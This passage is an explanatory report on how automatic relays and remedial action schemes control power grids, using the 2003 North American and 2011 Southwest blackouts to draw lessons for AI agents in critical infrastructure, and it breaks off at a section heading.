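# Safety lessons from automated grid control for AI agents in critical infrastructure

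## How a power grid is controlled automatically

Electric power grids have depended on automatic devices for decades. These devices disconnect faulty lines, adjust the output of power stations and, in an emergency, cut off customers, often before anyone in a control room has noticed a problem. Official inquiries into large blackouts have found that automatic action spread some of them, while others spread because people had to take a step by hand and took it too late. These findings are relevant to operators of grids and other critical infrastructure, who must now decide how much to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems do without human approval and what limits to set. That decision depends partly on how a grid works, and on which device does what and how fast.

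### Frequency, voltage and line limits

A grid consists of generators, high-voltage transmission lines, the substations that join them, and local networks that deliver power to customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the difficulty of running a grid to two physical facts. First, large amounts of electricity cannot be stored economically, so generators must produce it at the instant customers use it. Second, operators cannot send electricity along a chosen route, because it divides among all the paths open to it. Large batteries have partly eased the first constraint since 2004, but supply and demand must still balance at every moment, with a battery counting as a generator while it discharges and as a customer while it charges.

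A grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. Alternating current completes 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and the large rotating generators on a grid all turn in step with it. If demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and frequency falls. If generation exceeds demand, they speed up and frequency rises. Large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain.

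The first corrections need no central computer. When frequency falls, the energy stored in spinning generators, called inertia, slows the fall during the first seconds. Solar plants and batteries have no spinning mass tied to the grid, although their controls can imitate inertia with varying success. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, then raise generators' output as frequency drops. At a typical setting, a 3 Hz fall would raise output by a generator's full capacity, so a 0.1 Hz fall raises it by about 3 percent of capacity. Governors stop the fall but hold frequency below 60 Hz, and a slower process has to restore it.

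Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, has to be controlled more locally. Motors and transformers need energy that flows into their magnetic fields and back out again in every cycle. Engineers call this reactive power, to distinguish it from the real power that does useful work. Consuming reactive power lowers voltage, and injecting it from generators or capacitors raises voltage. Reactive power travels only short distances on heavily loaded lines, so a city that runs short cannot simply import more from far away, and its voltage may collapse. Voltage that is too high can break down insulation and cause arcs, and rising voltage was central to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

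Current heats a power line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps across and causes a short circuit. Each line therefore has a rating, which is the most power it may carry, and usually a higher emergency rating for short periods. Operators usually cannot reduce the flow on a single line directly, so they relieve an overloaded line mainly by changing how much each generator produces.

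### N-1 security and the cascade

When a line goes out of service, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines, each rated for 400 megawatts (MW), carry a total of 900 MW to a city. Each carries 300 MW, and every reading looks normal. Lightning then strikes one line, and a protection relay disconnects it. The relay is a device that measures local current and voltage and disconnects equipment when they cross a preset limit. The other two lines now carry 450 MW each. They heat up and sag, and one of them touches a tree. Its relay disconnects it too, leaving the last line to carry 900 MW, more than twice its rating. That line soon fails as well, and the city loses its whole supply.

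This is a cascade, a chain of outages in which each loss overloads or disturbs the remaining equipment and causes the next loss. Every relay in the example worked as its engineers intended and protected its own line from damage. The operators had already made the error by letting 900 MW flow. The N-1 security rule requires a grid to keep working within its limits after losing any single line, transformer or generator. Two lines can carry 800 MW, so the secure limit for three was 800 MW. For *n* identical parallel lines with rating *R*, the limit is (*n* − 1)*R*. Real lines differ, so operators find the limit with computer simulations that remove each piece of equipment in turn. Emergency ratings, which let lines carry more for a short time, can raise the limit. If each line could carry 450 MW for half an hour, operators might accept 900 MW, as long as they were sure they could reduce the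 flow in time.

The rule applies again after every loss. With one line gone, the secure limit for the remaining two is 400 MW, so a flow of 800 MW is no longer safe if another line fails. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the NERC policy in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand the next-worst single loss again. Until they do, the grid may not withstand another failure. A few areas plan for two simultaneous losses, for example where two lines share towers and a single lightning strike could disable both.

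### The layers of control, from fastest to slowest

Relays act first. Each one measures current and voltage at its own location and can open the circuit breakers around the equipment it protects. In a typical example from NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009), the relay takes two cycles to detect a fault and the breaker takes two more to open, about 0.07 seconds in all. For a fault at the far end of a line, some relays deliberately wait another 18 cycles, for a total of 22 cycles or 0.37 seconds, so that a relay closer to the fault can clear it first. Besides damaging equipment, a short circuit that lasts too long can throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid. In one of NERC's examples, a fault on a line at a power station must be cleared within nine cycles, or 0.15 seconds, to prevent this.

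A remedial action scheme protects more than one piece of equipment. It monitors conditions, often at several substations, and disconnects (or "trips") generation, customers or lines when a preset combination occurs. A scheme for the three lines above might disconnect 100 MW of customers in the city as soon as any one line trips, which would hold the other two at 400 MW each. Operators could then allow 900 MW to flow in normal conditions, but they would depend on the scheme working. A scheme that stops generators from falling out of step has to act within a fraction of a second, whereas one that relieves an overheating line can wait longer.

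Automatic load shedding is the last defence against a collapse of frequency or voltage. It commonly uses relays that measure frequency and disconnect preset blocks of customers within fractions of a second or a few seconds after the frequency falls to a threshold. An earlier standard from SERC, the body that oversees reliability in the southeastern United States, set the lowest threshold at 58.4 Hz or above and spaced the thresholds 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart, each with a delay of at least six cycles (0.1 seconds). Stepped thresholds allow the relays to disconnect only a few customers when the shortfall is small. NERC's *PRC-006-2*, an older version of the continent-wide standard, required designs to handle a shortfall of up to 25 percent of demand.

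Load shedding works only if generators stay connected while it takes effect. Relays disconnect generators at low frequency to protect their turbines, but a generator that disconnects too early worsens the power shortage. For the northeastern states and eastern Canada, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* therefore coordinates load-shedding and generator relay settings. Load shedding must prevent frequency from staying below 59.5 Hz for more than 30 seconds, and owners must set their generators' relays on or below a published curve. If an older unit cannot comply, the standard calls for extra load shedding to compensate for its early disconnection.

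Automatic generation control deals with the ordinary mismatches that remain. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008) defines it as equipment that adjusts an area's generation from a central location to keep the area's exchanges with its neighbours on schedule, with an allowance for frequency. The software collects data every two to six seconds and calculates a single figure, the area control error. Apart from small corrections, the formula is

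ACE = (NI<sub>A</sub> − NI<sub>S</sub>) − 10*B*(F<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>S</sub>)

where NI<sub>A</sub> and NI<sub>S</sub> are the actual and scheduled net flow out of the area in megawatts, F<sub>A</sub> and F<sub>S</sub> are the actual and scheduled frequency, and *B* is the area's share of the duty to support frequency, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. NERC works through an area that has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz and *B* is −50. The first term gives −10 MW, the second adds 5 MW, and the result is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high, because it is taking more than it bought. The software then sends signals to raise or lower the output of participating generators, and the correction takes effect over roughly one to ten minutes. It cannot open a line or disconnect a customer.

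Economic dispatch sets the level around which those adjustments are made. It uses forecast demand, each generator's cost, the network's limits and an estimate of the grid's present condition to calculate the cheapest set of outputs within those limits. In 2004, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described generation schedules as typically hourly. Many market operators now repeat the calculation every five minutes. Dispatch can also apply N-1 limits in advance, for instance by holding the three lines to 800 MW even when cheaper power is available at the far end.

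Human operators have the widest authority but respond most slowly. They work from alarms, simulations and telephone calls, and they may start generators, switch lines or order load shedding. Their actions take from minutes to the half hour that the 2003 policy allowed. Faster controls have less discretion because the devices that act within a second follow conditions that engineers set months or years earlier, and they cannot weigh an unforeseen situation as operators can.

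### Dependability and security

A fast device with a fixed rule can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Protection engineers use "dependability" for the certainty that a relay will operate correctly when needed, and "security" for the certainty that it will not operate when it should not. (This security is unrelated to N-1 security or protection against hackers.) A failure of dependability leaves a fault in place for longer, until relays further away clear it, usually disconnecting more equipment in the process. A failure of security disconnects healthy equipment.

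A relay can fail to trip when it should or trip when it should not, and adding a second relay reduces one of these errors but increases the other, as NERC points out. Suppose that two relays err independently, and that each makes either error on 1 percent of the occasions when it could. If either relay alone can open the breaker, a fault goes uncleared only when both fail, which happens 0.01 percent of the time, but wrong trips rise to 1.99 percent. If the breaker opens only when both relays agree, wrong trips fall to 0.01 percent, but 1.99 percent of faults go uncleared.

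Engineers also have to choose which error to risk when a communication link fails. In one common design, relays at the two ends of a line trip when they detect a nearby fault, unless a blocking signal from the other end shows that the fault is outside the line. If the link is dead, no blocking signal arrives, and a fault elsewhere can disconnect a healthy line. Another design requires a permission signal before a fast trip, so a real fault may last longer if the link is dead.

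Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, analysed the misoperations, or cases where protection did not work as intended, that utilities reported to NERC for 2016 to 2020. Unnecessary trips made up 95.5 percent of them, failures to trip 3.14 percent and slow trips the rest. Incorrect settings were the largest single cause, at about 23 percent. A relay has far more occasions to stay still than to act, and a failure to trip can do much more harm than an unnecessary trip, so these figures do not prove that engineers have weighed the two risks wrongly. But just over half of all the misoperations were unnecessary trips during a fault on other equipment, when the grid had already lost a component or was about to. In the three-line example, a flow of 800 MW is secure against one fault but not against a fault combined with an unnecessary trip.

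Such errors are uncommon for any one relay, but a continent has so many relays that they happen routinely. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, counted 53 misoperations among 1,223 protection operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 percent for the Midwest Reliability Organization's region in 2024, the lowest there in six years. NERC still treats misoperations as a concern because a single one can make an event much more severe, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) notes.

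### Learned controllers and language-model agents

A relay with a fixed setting follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "open the breaker if the current exceeds this value for this long". Anyone with the settings can work out its intended response to any input. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the controller scores well in a simulator or on past data. It can use measurements from the whole grid and choose among many actions, but engineers generally cannot work out its response to a new situation from those numbers and have to test it. A language-model agent is a system trained on text that plans and acts in several steps through software tools. It might read a list of alarms, simulate the loss of a line and then propose a switching order. Unlike a relay, it may take different steps when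 given the same input twice, and what it can do depends on the tools people give it.

Grid protection engineers are at an early stage with AI. In July, Ndusorouwa (2026) reported in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* that a NERC working group on protection had brainstormed uses for AI the month before, and that a small group would write a short paper. The report also lists research by the Electric Power Research Institute on an AI tool for reading substation diagrams and developing relay settings. With such a tool, AI would help write the rule, and an ordinary relay would still apply it.

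## Protection relays and the 2003 North American blackout

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began slowly, as northern Ohio lost one transmission line after another over an hour, several of them to contact with trees. Failed alarms and a stalled state estimator (software that infers the condition of the whole grid from incomplete measurements) kept the local utility's operators from noticing. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a major line that had no fault on it. Within seven minutes, tens of millions of people across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario had lost power. Relays disconnected many of the lines lost in those seven minutes, and they operated according to their settings.

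### How a distance relay locates a fault

The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay. It measures the voltage *V* and the current *I* at one end of a line and calculates the apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*, in ohms. During a short circuit, the voltage at the fault is close to zero, so the relay measures only the voltage needed to drive the current through the wire between it and the fault. The impedance of that wire increases with its length. At roughly 0.6 ohms per mile, a typical value for a 345-kilovolt (kV) line, a reading of 30 ohms means the fault is about 50 miles away. The relay trips if the apparent impedance stays below a preset limit, called its reach, for a preset time.

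The cascade chapter of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the three zones, or reaches, that each relay usually has. Zone 1 covers about 80 percent of the line and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because the relay cannot measure precisely enough to tell a fault just inside the line from one just beyond it. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and it waits briefly so that relays nearer the fault can act first. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one to two seconds. It is a backup that clears a fault on a neighbouring line if the relay or breaker there has failed.

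On a 100-mile line with an impedance of 60 ohms, zone 1 would reach 48 ohms, zone 2 perhaps 72 and zone 3 perhaps 120. Zone 3's long reach makes it useful as a backup, but also makes it the most likely to respond to something other than a fault.

### How heavy load can look like a fault

A line in normal service also has an apparent impedance, because it has a voltage and carries a current. Engineers can calculate it from the line's voltage and its total power flow. For a three-phase line with voltage *V* between its conductors and apparent power |*S*|, which combines real and reactive power, the voltage on each phase is *V*/√3 and the current is |*S*|/(√3*V*). Dividing one by the other gives

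|*Z*| = *V*²/|*S*|

With *V* in kilovolts and |*S*| in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the formula gives impedance in ohms. A 345 kV line carrying 1,000 MVA has an apparent impedance of 345²/1,000, or about 119 ohms. If neighbouring lines then fail, the flow might rise to 1,500 MVA and the voltage might sag by a tenth to 310.5 kV. The apparent impedance would fall to 310.5²/1,500, or about 64 ohms, almost half its earlier value, even though the line itself has no fault. Because the formula squares the voltage, a shortage of reactive power, which lowers voltage, brings relays closer to tripping even when flows stay the same.

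Whether 64 ohms causes a trip also depends on the mix of real and reactive power. A fault draws almost entirely reactive power through the line, while ordinary load is mostly real power. Engineers express the mix as an angle, which is about 85 degrees for a fault on a high-voltage line and usually well under 30 for load. A common relay design has its full reach only near the fault angle, and on a diagram its tripping region is a circle. For a zone 3 reach of 120 ohms at 85 degrees, the reach at any other angle *φ* is 120 × cos(85° − *φ*). At 10 degrees the reach is only 31 ohms, so a 64-ohm load is outside the circle. At 30 degrees it grows to 69 ohms, and the same load trips the line. An overloaded line in a region with sagging voltage tends to carry more current, at a lower voltage, with a larger share of reactive power, and all three changes move the relay's reading toward the circle.

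### The cascade after 16:05:57

The line between the Sammis and Star substations tripped at 16:05:57. It was the last 345 kV path from southeastern Ohio into the north of the state. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no fault on the line and no major power swing at the time. The line's load exceeded its emergency rating, its voltage was low, and its reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Together, these conditions brought the apparent impedance inside zone 3.

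The grid stayed stable for three minutes afterwards. More lines in Ohio overloaded and tripped, but after each loss the power settled onto the remaining lines. At 16:08:59 a 345 kV line through central Ohio went out after a rapid series of ground-fault trips, automatic reconnections and a zone 3 trip. Seven seconds later a zone 3 relay disconnected the line from East Lima to Fostoria Central, where voltage had dropped to 80 percent of normal. Cleveland and Toledo had lost their main supply from the south and west, so they drew power from Michigan instead, and the flow into northern Ohio from there jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW.

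Lines within Michigan began to trip at 16:10:36. Engineers there had set several zone 2 relays to work like zone 3, overreaching their lines by more than 200 percent, with no deliberate delay for backup. The Argenta to Battle Creek line opened, reconnected automatically within a second and opened again. Automatic reconnection normally helps because most faults are brief, but in that second the grids at the two ends had moved 70 degrees out of phase. The line had no device to check for this before the breaker closed. The Task Force found no evidence that the mistimed reconnection damaged nearby generators, but it recommended studying whether such lines need the check.

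At 16:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay opened the last 345 kV line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania. Since 16:06:01, zone 3 relays and the zone 2 relays set to operate like them had disconnected thirteen important lines besides Sammis-Star. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now import power only through Ontario, so power flowed around Lake Erie from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from around 300 MW to 3,700 MW in about a second. By 16:10:40 it had reversed, and 2,100 MW was flowing from Michigan into Ontario.

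A surge of this size could trip relays that had no zone 3. Zone 1 acts without a timer and covers most of a line whatever its length, so a long line has a large zone 1. Two lines from Homer City in Pennsylvania to New York, 177 and 207 miles long, both opened at about 16:10:39. The last major link between the Northeast and the rest of the eastern grid, a 500 kV line from New Jersey to New York, opened at 16:10:45. The Northeast was then cut off from about 3,700 MW of generation that had been supplying it.

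The isolated region then broke into smaller islands, most with too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected more than 10,000 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, but more than 508 generating units also shut down. Of these, 6 percent tripped before 16:10:38.6 and 10 percent in the next seven seconds. The other 84 percent tripped after the islands had formed, many during load shedding. Some had settings that engineers had not coordinated with load shedding, and some tripped in conditions that posed no real danger to them. For example, certain undervoltage relays acted at 90 percent of normal voltage or higher, although a motor stalls only at about 70 percent. Most of the affected area had lost power by the time the remaining lines between Ontario and eastern Michigan opened at 16:11:57. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power because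 generation there roughly matched demand when they separated.

The Task Force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays "the common mode of failure" that accelerated the blackout's geographic spread. None of the relays had broken. Engineers had followed similar practices in setting them on many lines, so the relays responded in the same way to the same stress. Each trip was a plausible reaction to the local reading, but it moved more load onto neighbouring lines and brought their relays closer to tripping.

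### How much time slower trips might have bought

According to the Task Force, these relays did not cause the blackout, but they certainly expanded it and made it spread faster. It reasoned that without a relay, an overloaded line fails only when the wire sags enough to touch something, which takes far longer than the one or two seconds of a zone 3 timer. Ohio's Dale to West Canton line carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes that afternoon before it tripped. The other lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes each if relays had not tripped them.

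The grid could also have withstood a slower sequence of losses. Generators began to fall out of step no earlier than 16:10:38, after the relays had cut the paths across Ohio and Michigan. Before that, power flows would probably have settled after each ground fault, as they had after the earlier ones. If this overloaded but stable period had lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, people might have recognised the problem and disconnected customers in Ohio to relieve the lines.

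It is less certain that the operators would have used the time. The Task Force wrote that even sophisticated modelling could not predict how long each line would have held, since that depended on wind, tension and the clearance under every span. The utility's operators had also just spent an hour without realizing that their grid was failing, and with the same faulty software they might not have realized it in another half hour. Automatic load shedding for low voltage would have worked without their noticing the problem, but Cleveland and Akron did not have it. In the Task Force's modelling, such a scheme might have acted at or before the East Lima trip at 16:09:06 and removed enough load to reduce the overloads that spread the cascade. Shedding 1,500 MW in the area before Sammis-Star tripped might have prevented the blackout.

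One kind of automation acted too readily in Ohio, which also lacked another kind that might have contained the damage. But more automation would not have helped everywhere. The Task Force also considered schemes that would split the grid ahead of an approaching surge, and advised against them. The split could have set off oscillations as harmful as the surge, and no event on August 14 could have triggered it in time.

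### The risk of waiting, and the loadability rule

Protection engineers have good reasons not to make relays slow or less likely to trip. Excessive current can melt conductors. A generator that disconnects in time can help restore the grid, but a damaged one may be out of service for months. Faults that stay on the line also endanger the wider grid. Of the 53 misoperations in WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. Some trips in 2003 limited the blackout. When the long Pennsylvania lines opened, they helped separate the failing area from the rest of the eastern grid, which was mostly unaffected.

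These reasons apply fully to short circuits, which relays may have to clear within about a tenth of a second. They are much weaker for overloads, which most lines can carry for minutes. A zone 3 relay that trips a line after two seconds of overload acts well before the overload endangers the line. Engineers can therefore keep fast protection against faults and stop relays from tripping on load, as long as the relay settings distinguish between the two.

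The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made this a legal requirement in March 2010, nearly seven years after the blackout. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved a NERC standard, PRC-023-1, which requires owners to set relays that respond to load current so that they still detect faults but do not limit the power a line can carry. Under the main criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for loads lasting about four hours. Engineers check this at 85 percent of normal voltage and a power factor angle of 30 degrees, which represents a heavily loaded line in a grid short of reactive power. The standard allows other criteria for lines where the main one does not fit.

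For a 345 kV line rated at 1,200 MVA, the lowest apparent impedance the relay must tolerate at 30 degrees is

0.85 × 345² / (1.5 × 1,200) ≈ 56 ohms

The 120-ohm zone 3 relay described earlier fails this test because it reaches 69 ohms at that angle. Its owner could shorten the reach to about 98 ohms, or 56 ohms at 30 degrees. The relay would then not trip on the 64-ohm overload but would still cover the whole 60-ohm line and a good part of the next one. Many newer relays can also exclude the load region from the circle while keeping the full reach for faults.

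Shortening a relay's reach may still remove some backup protection. If a breaker at a distant substation sticks, the relay may not detect the fault beyond that breaker, so the owner may need a second relay or a separate breaker-failure scheme at that substation. Many regions had already accepted this tradeoff before 2003 and removed zone 3 relays from lines of 230 kV and above. Even under the rule, a relay set exactly to the criterion would trip at about 141 percent of the line's rating, instead of 150, if voltage fell to 80 percent, as it did on the East Lima line. A fast power swing can still bring a reading inside zone 1, and NERC has a separate standard for relays exposed to swings.

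The loadability standard has since reached its sixth version, and owners still need help applying it. In July 2026, Ndusorouwa reported that NERC's technical committee had not yet approved guidance meant to clarify the criteria and make their use more consistent.

The Task Force asked for a similar balance in generator protection settings, which should be tight enough to protect the machine from the grid but wide enough to keep it connected as long as possible. It described this as risk management, weighing the needs of customers and the grid against those of individual assets. An owner who pays to repair a turbine but not for a regional blackout has reason to choose the tighter setting.

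### Hidden failures

The zone 3 relays of 2003 had no defects. In the 1990s, the engineers James Thorp, Arun Phadke and colleagues studied defective relays. They used the term "hidden failure" for a permanent defect that goes unnoticed until another event on the grid exposes it and directly causes the relay to disconnect healthy equipment.

A simple example is a zone 3 timer whose output has stuck in the position that means "the delay has passed". In normal service the apparent impedance is far outside zone 3, so the relay does nothing and appears healthy, perhaps for years. Then lightning strikes a neighbouring line and causes a fault within zone 3. The relay should wait a second or two while that line's own relay clears the fault, but it trips at once, and the grid loses both lines. The defect matters only for faults inside the relay's zone 3, which researchers call its region of vulnerability.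 Incorrect settings can stay hidden in the same way.

A common assumption behind N-1 security is that losses are independent, which would make two at almost the same moment very rare. Hidden failures weaken this assumption because the first loss can cause the second. Suppose a fault falls within the reach of six neighbouring relays, and each has a 1 percent chance of a defect that this fault would expose. The chance of at least one extra trip is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6 percent.

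NERC's records fit this pattern. Its *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that met its criteria for analysis, of which 34 (57 percent) involved misoperations, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. Misoperations are therefore common in the more serious disturbances, but these shares overstate how often an ordinary fault leads to one, because a fault that relays clear correctly is less likely to become a reportable event. According to the Electricity Forum's *NERC launches initiative to address outages*, NERC said in an earlier letter that protection systems had contributed to every major disturbance since 1965. Those disturbances include the 2003 blackout, in which relays followed their settings, so repairing defective relays would remove only part of the problem.

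### How often relays misoperate, and why

North American utilities reported 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 protection operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, according to NERC. The rate was 6.4 percent in 2020, and the 2024 count of misoperations was the lowest of the five years. But in the northeastern region, which includes New York, New England and eastern Canada, the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent in a single year. Flooding caused an unusual number of misoperations there, and some equipment misoperated repeatedly before its owners had finished correcting it. The region also had fewer protection operations in total, probably in part because of better weather and tree trimming, which was good for the grid but raised the misoperation rate.

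Many misoperations came from mistakes people made before the relay had to act. NERC attributes 43 percent of misoperations in 2024 to human performance, with 26 percent from incorrect settings, 9 percent from workers leaving equipment in the wrong condition, and 4 percent each from design errors and logic errors. Relay failures and malfunctions were the other leading cause. In the western grid, WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributed 41 percent of cases to incorrect settings and 14 percent to relay failures. Modern digital relays have not removed these problems. *State of Reliability* notes that automated devices have brought a growing set of rules and dependencies, and *NERC MISOPS*, a study of older NERC data, tied a significant number of misoperations to microprocessor relays.

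A yearly misoperation rate is a poor guide to the risk of a cascade because each misoperation counts as a separate event. The fourteen zone 3 trips of August 14 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 2024 rate. They were dangerous because they happened within five minutes of one another, on lines that depended on each other.

NERC's protection working group wants to look more closely at causes. Ndusorouwa described plans for a first annual analysis by the end of 2026, written for protection engineers and focused on incorrect settings and relay failures. The Electric Power Research Institute is studying an AI tool for developing relay settings, which would address incorrect settings, the larger of these two causes. The tool could catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss, but if many utilities used it, an error in the tool could put the same wrong setting into relays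 on neighbouring lines.

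## Automatic emergency schemes and the 2011 Southwest blackout

The relays that spread the 2003 blackout each protected a single line or transformer. A remedial action scheme instead disconnects healthy equipment, or customers, in one place to relieve trouble elsewhere. On September 8, 2011, two such schemes, set by different companies, acted 23 seconds apart in southern California. Both worked as set, and together they helped turn the collapse of one small network into a blackout for 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico's Baja California. Each customer is one meter, and FERC (2015) puts the number of people affected at more than 5 million.

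### How a remedial action scheme is built

A scheme typically has four parts: an arming condition, a trigger, some logic and an action. In the earlier example of three lines rated at 400 MW each, the scheme would arm only when the total flow exceeded 800 MW, because below that level two lines can carry the full flow if the third is lost. The trigger would be the opening of any one line. The logic would subtract 800 MW from the flow measured just before the loss, and the action would disconnect customers using that much power. At a flow of 860 MW, the scheme would disconnect 60 MW. The arming condition also protects against mistakes such as a false signal that a line has opened, which would disconnect nobody at a flow of 700 MW.

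GE Vernova's *Wide Area Special Protection* describes a scheme in Phoenix, Arizona, that disconnects customers after the loss of large generating units. Triggering it on low frequency alone could have disconnected customers by mistake, so its designers had relays measure each unit's output and add the outputs for each pair. The scheme arms when a pair's output exceeds a set point. If large units are then lost, it disconnects customers in small blocks at many places around the city.

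Some triggers detect a particular event, such as a breaker opening. Others respond to a measurement, such as the current on a line, whatever caused it to rise. Triggers based on measurements can respond to events that nobody listed in advance, but some of those events may call for a different action from the one the scheme takes. Both schemes in the 2011 blackout used measurements.

### Why operators use schemes in place of new lines

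A high-voltage line is expensive and takes years to build, so a scheme, which consists mostly of relays, communication links and software, can be a cheaper and faster alternative. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) gives other reasons for installing one, such as covering a temporary weakness during construction or acting where operators would be too slow. GE Vernova's *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes* argues that eliminating blackouts would make electricity unreasonably expensive, and that automatic schemes are a cost-effective way to reduce them. GE Vernova has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells grid protection equipment, but grid operators, who do not sell it, weigh schemes against new lines similarly.

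One example is HumeLink, a pair of 500 kV lines planned for New South Wales. According to the *2024 General Power System Risk Review* by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), losing both lines during heavy northward flow could cause the voltage at their northern end to collapse. In the cases AEMO studied, preventing this required disconnecting more than 1,000 MW of generation and load. Another 500 kV link near Sydney would greatly reduce the risk. AEMO recommended that the lines' owner develop an emergency scheme, if one proved viable, before HumeLink opened. It also recommended cheaper precautions such as surge arresters.

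The same review lists the "proliferation" of remedial action schemes among the challenges to keeping the grid stable. In its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026), the grid operator AEMO favours a scheme only where the risk is present for long periods, the design is simple, and the scheme adds no significant risk of incorrect operation or unwanted interactions. For a danger that lasts only hours, such as destructive winds, limiting power flows beforehand may be better. That usually means buying more expensive power, but it avoids relying on a device to operate correctly in an emergency.

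### The eleven minutes

San Diego relied heavily on two import routes that afternoon. A 500 kV line from Arizona carried 1,372 MW, and five 230 kV lines carried 1,302 MW south from the switchyard at the San Onofre nuclear plant. Both flows were well within their official limits. Inland, the Imperial Irrigation District ran a smaller network at lower voltages. A 230 kV connection called the S Line linked it to San Diego's grid.

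According to FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012), a technician in Arizona skipped a critical step while isolating a capacitor bank, and the 500 kV line tripped at 15:27:39. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive this kind of loss. The flow on the San Onofre lines rose by 84 percent, and about 12 percent of the lost line's power moved onto the district's network. The load on two of the district's transformers jumped to 130 percent of their normal rating. The district had set the transformers' relays to trip at 127 percent, so both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds.

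Each further loss added current to the San Onofre lines. Southern California Edison had installed a scheme there to open all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 MW.

| Time | Event | Current on the San Onofre lines afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line from Arizona trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | The district's two Coachella Valley transformers begin to trip | 6,700 |
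| 15:32:10 | The district's Ramon transformer trips | 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Six more transformers and a power plant trip in and around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay opens a line into the district's El Centro substation | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 |
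| 15:38:21 | Edison's scheme opens the San Onofre lines | 0 |

The zone 3 trip left the southern part of the district's network with the S Line as its only outside supply. When northward flow on the line passed 269 MW, the S Line scheme tripped generators just across the border in Mexico to reduce it. But the flow now depended on how much power the area consumed, so tripping generators elsewhere could do little to lower it. San Diego had been using the power from those generators and now drew more through San Onofre. Four seconds later, the S Line was still carrying more than its second limit of 289 MW, so the scheme opened the line.

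After 26 seconds with current above 8,000 amps, Edison's scheme separated San Diego, Baja California and Yuma as a single island with far too little generation. Load shedding began in less than a second, but generators were tripping at the same time. In Baja California, load shedding removed 512 MW of demand while about 590 MW of generation disconnected. Mexico's state utility had designed its load shedding for a different island. The whole area had lost power 17 seconds after the separation.

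Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they had stayed connected to the part of the grid that still had power. Their turbines sped up briefly when the lines opened, and the turbine controls tripped the units. The shutdown happened to help the rest of the western grid, which had too much generation because it had just lost 3,400 MW of demand.

### The inquiry's simulations

The official investigators simulated the event again with each scheme changed. If the S Line scheme had opened only the line and left the Mexican generators running, the current at San Onofre would have settled at about 7,730 amps. Edison's scheme would not have acted, and only the Imperial Irrigation District, with about 146,000 customers, would have lost power. But that current is only 270 amps, or about 3 percent, below the scheme's trigger level, a thin margin for a simulation of a collapsing grid. The investigators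 wrote in one place that Edison's scheme "might not" have operated and in another that it would not have.

Removing the S Line scheme would not have prevented the blackout in San Diego. The district would have kept drawing power through the S Line, and the current at San Onofre would have stayed above 8,000 amps. Opening the line removed the district's demand and cut that current by about 800 amps, but the scheme had already added about 1,100 amps by tripping the generators.

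In another simulation, the investigators left out Edison's scheme, and San Diego and Baja California kept their power. Voltages in San Diego were acceptable, and there were minor overloads around San Onofre. The findings list Yuma once among the areas that would have kept power and once among those that would have collapsed. Either way, cutting off San Diego did far more damage than the overload would have done.

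The investigators also tested what would happen if Edison's scheme operated by mistake while the rest of the grid was working normally. If San Diego's demand was above about 3,500 MW, the likely result was a voltage collapse and a blackout in the city. Demand had exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, almost 10 percent of the year. The inquiry recommended that Edison and California's grid operator consider switching the scheme off until they had checked it.

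### Why the schemes had escaped study

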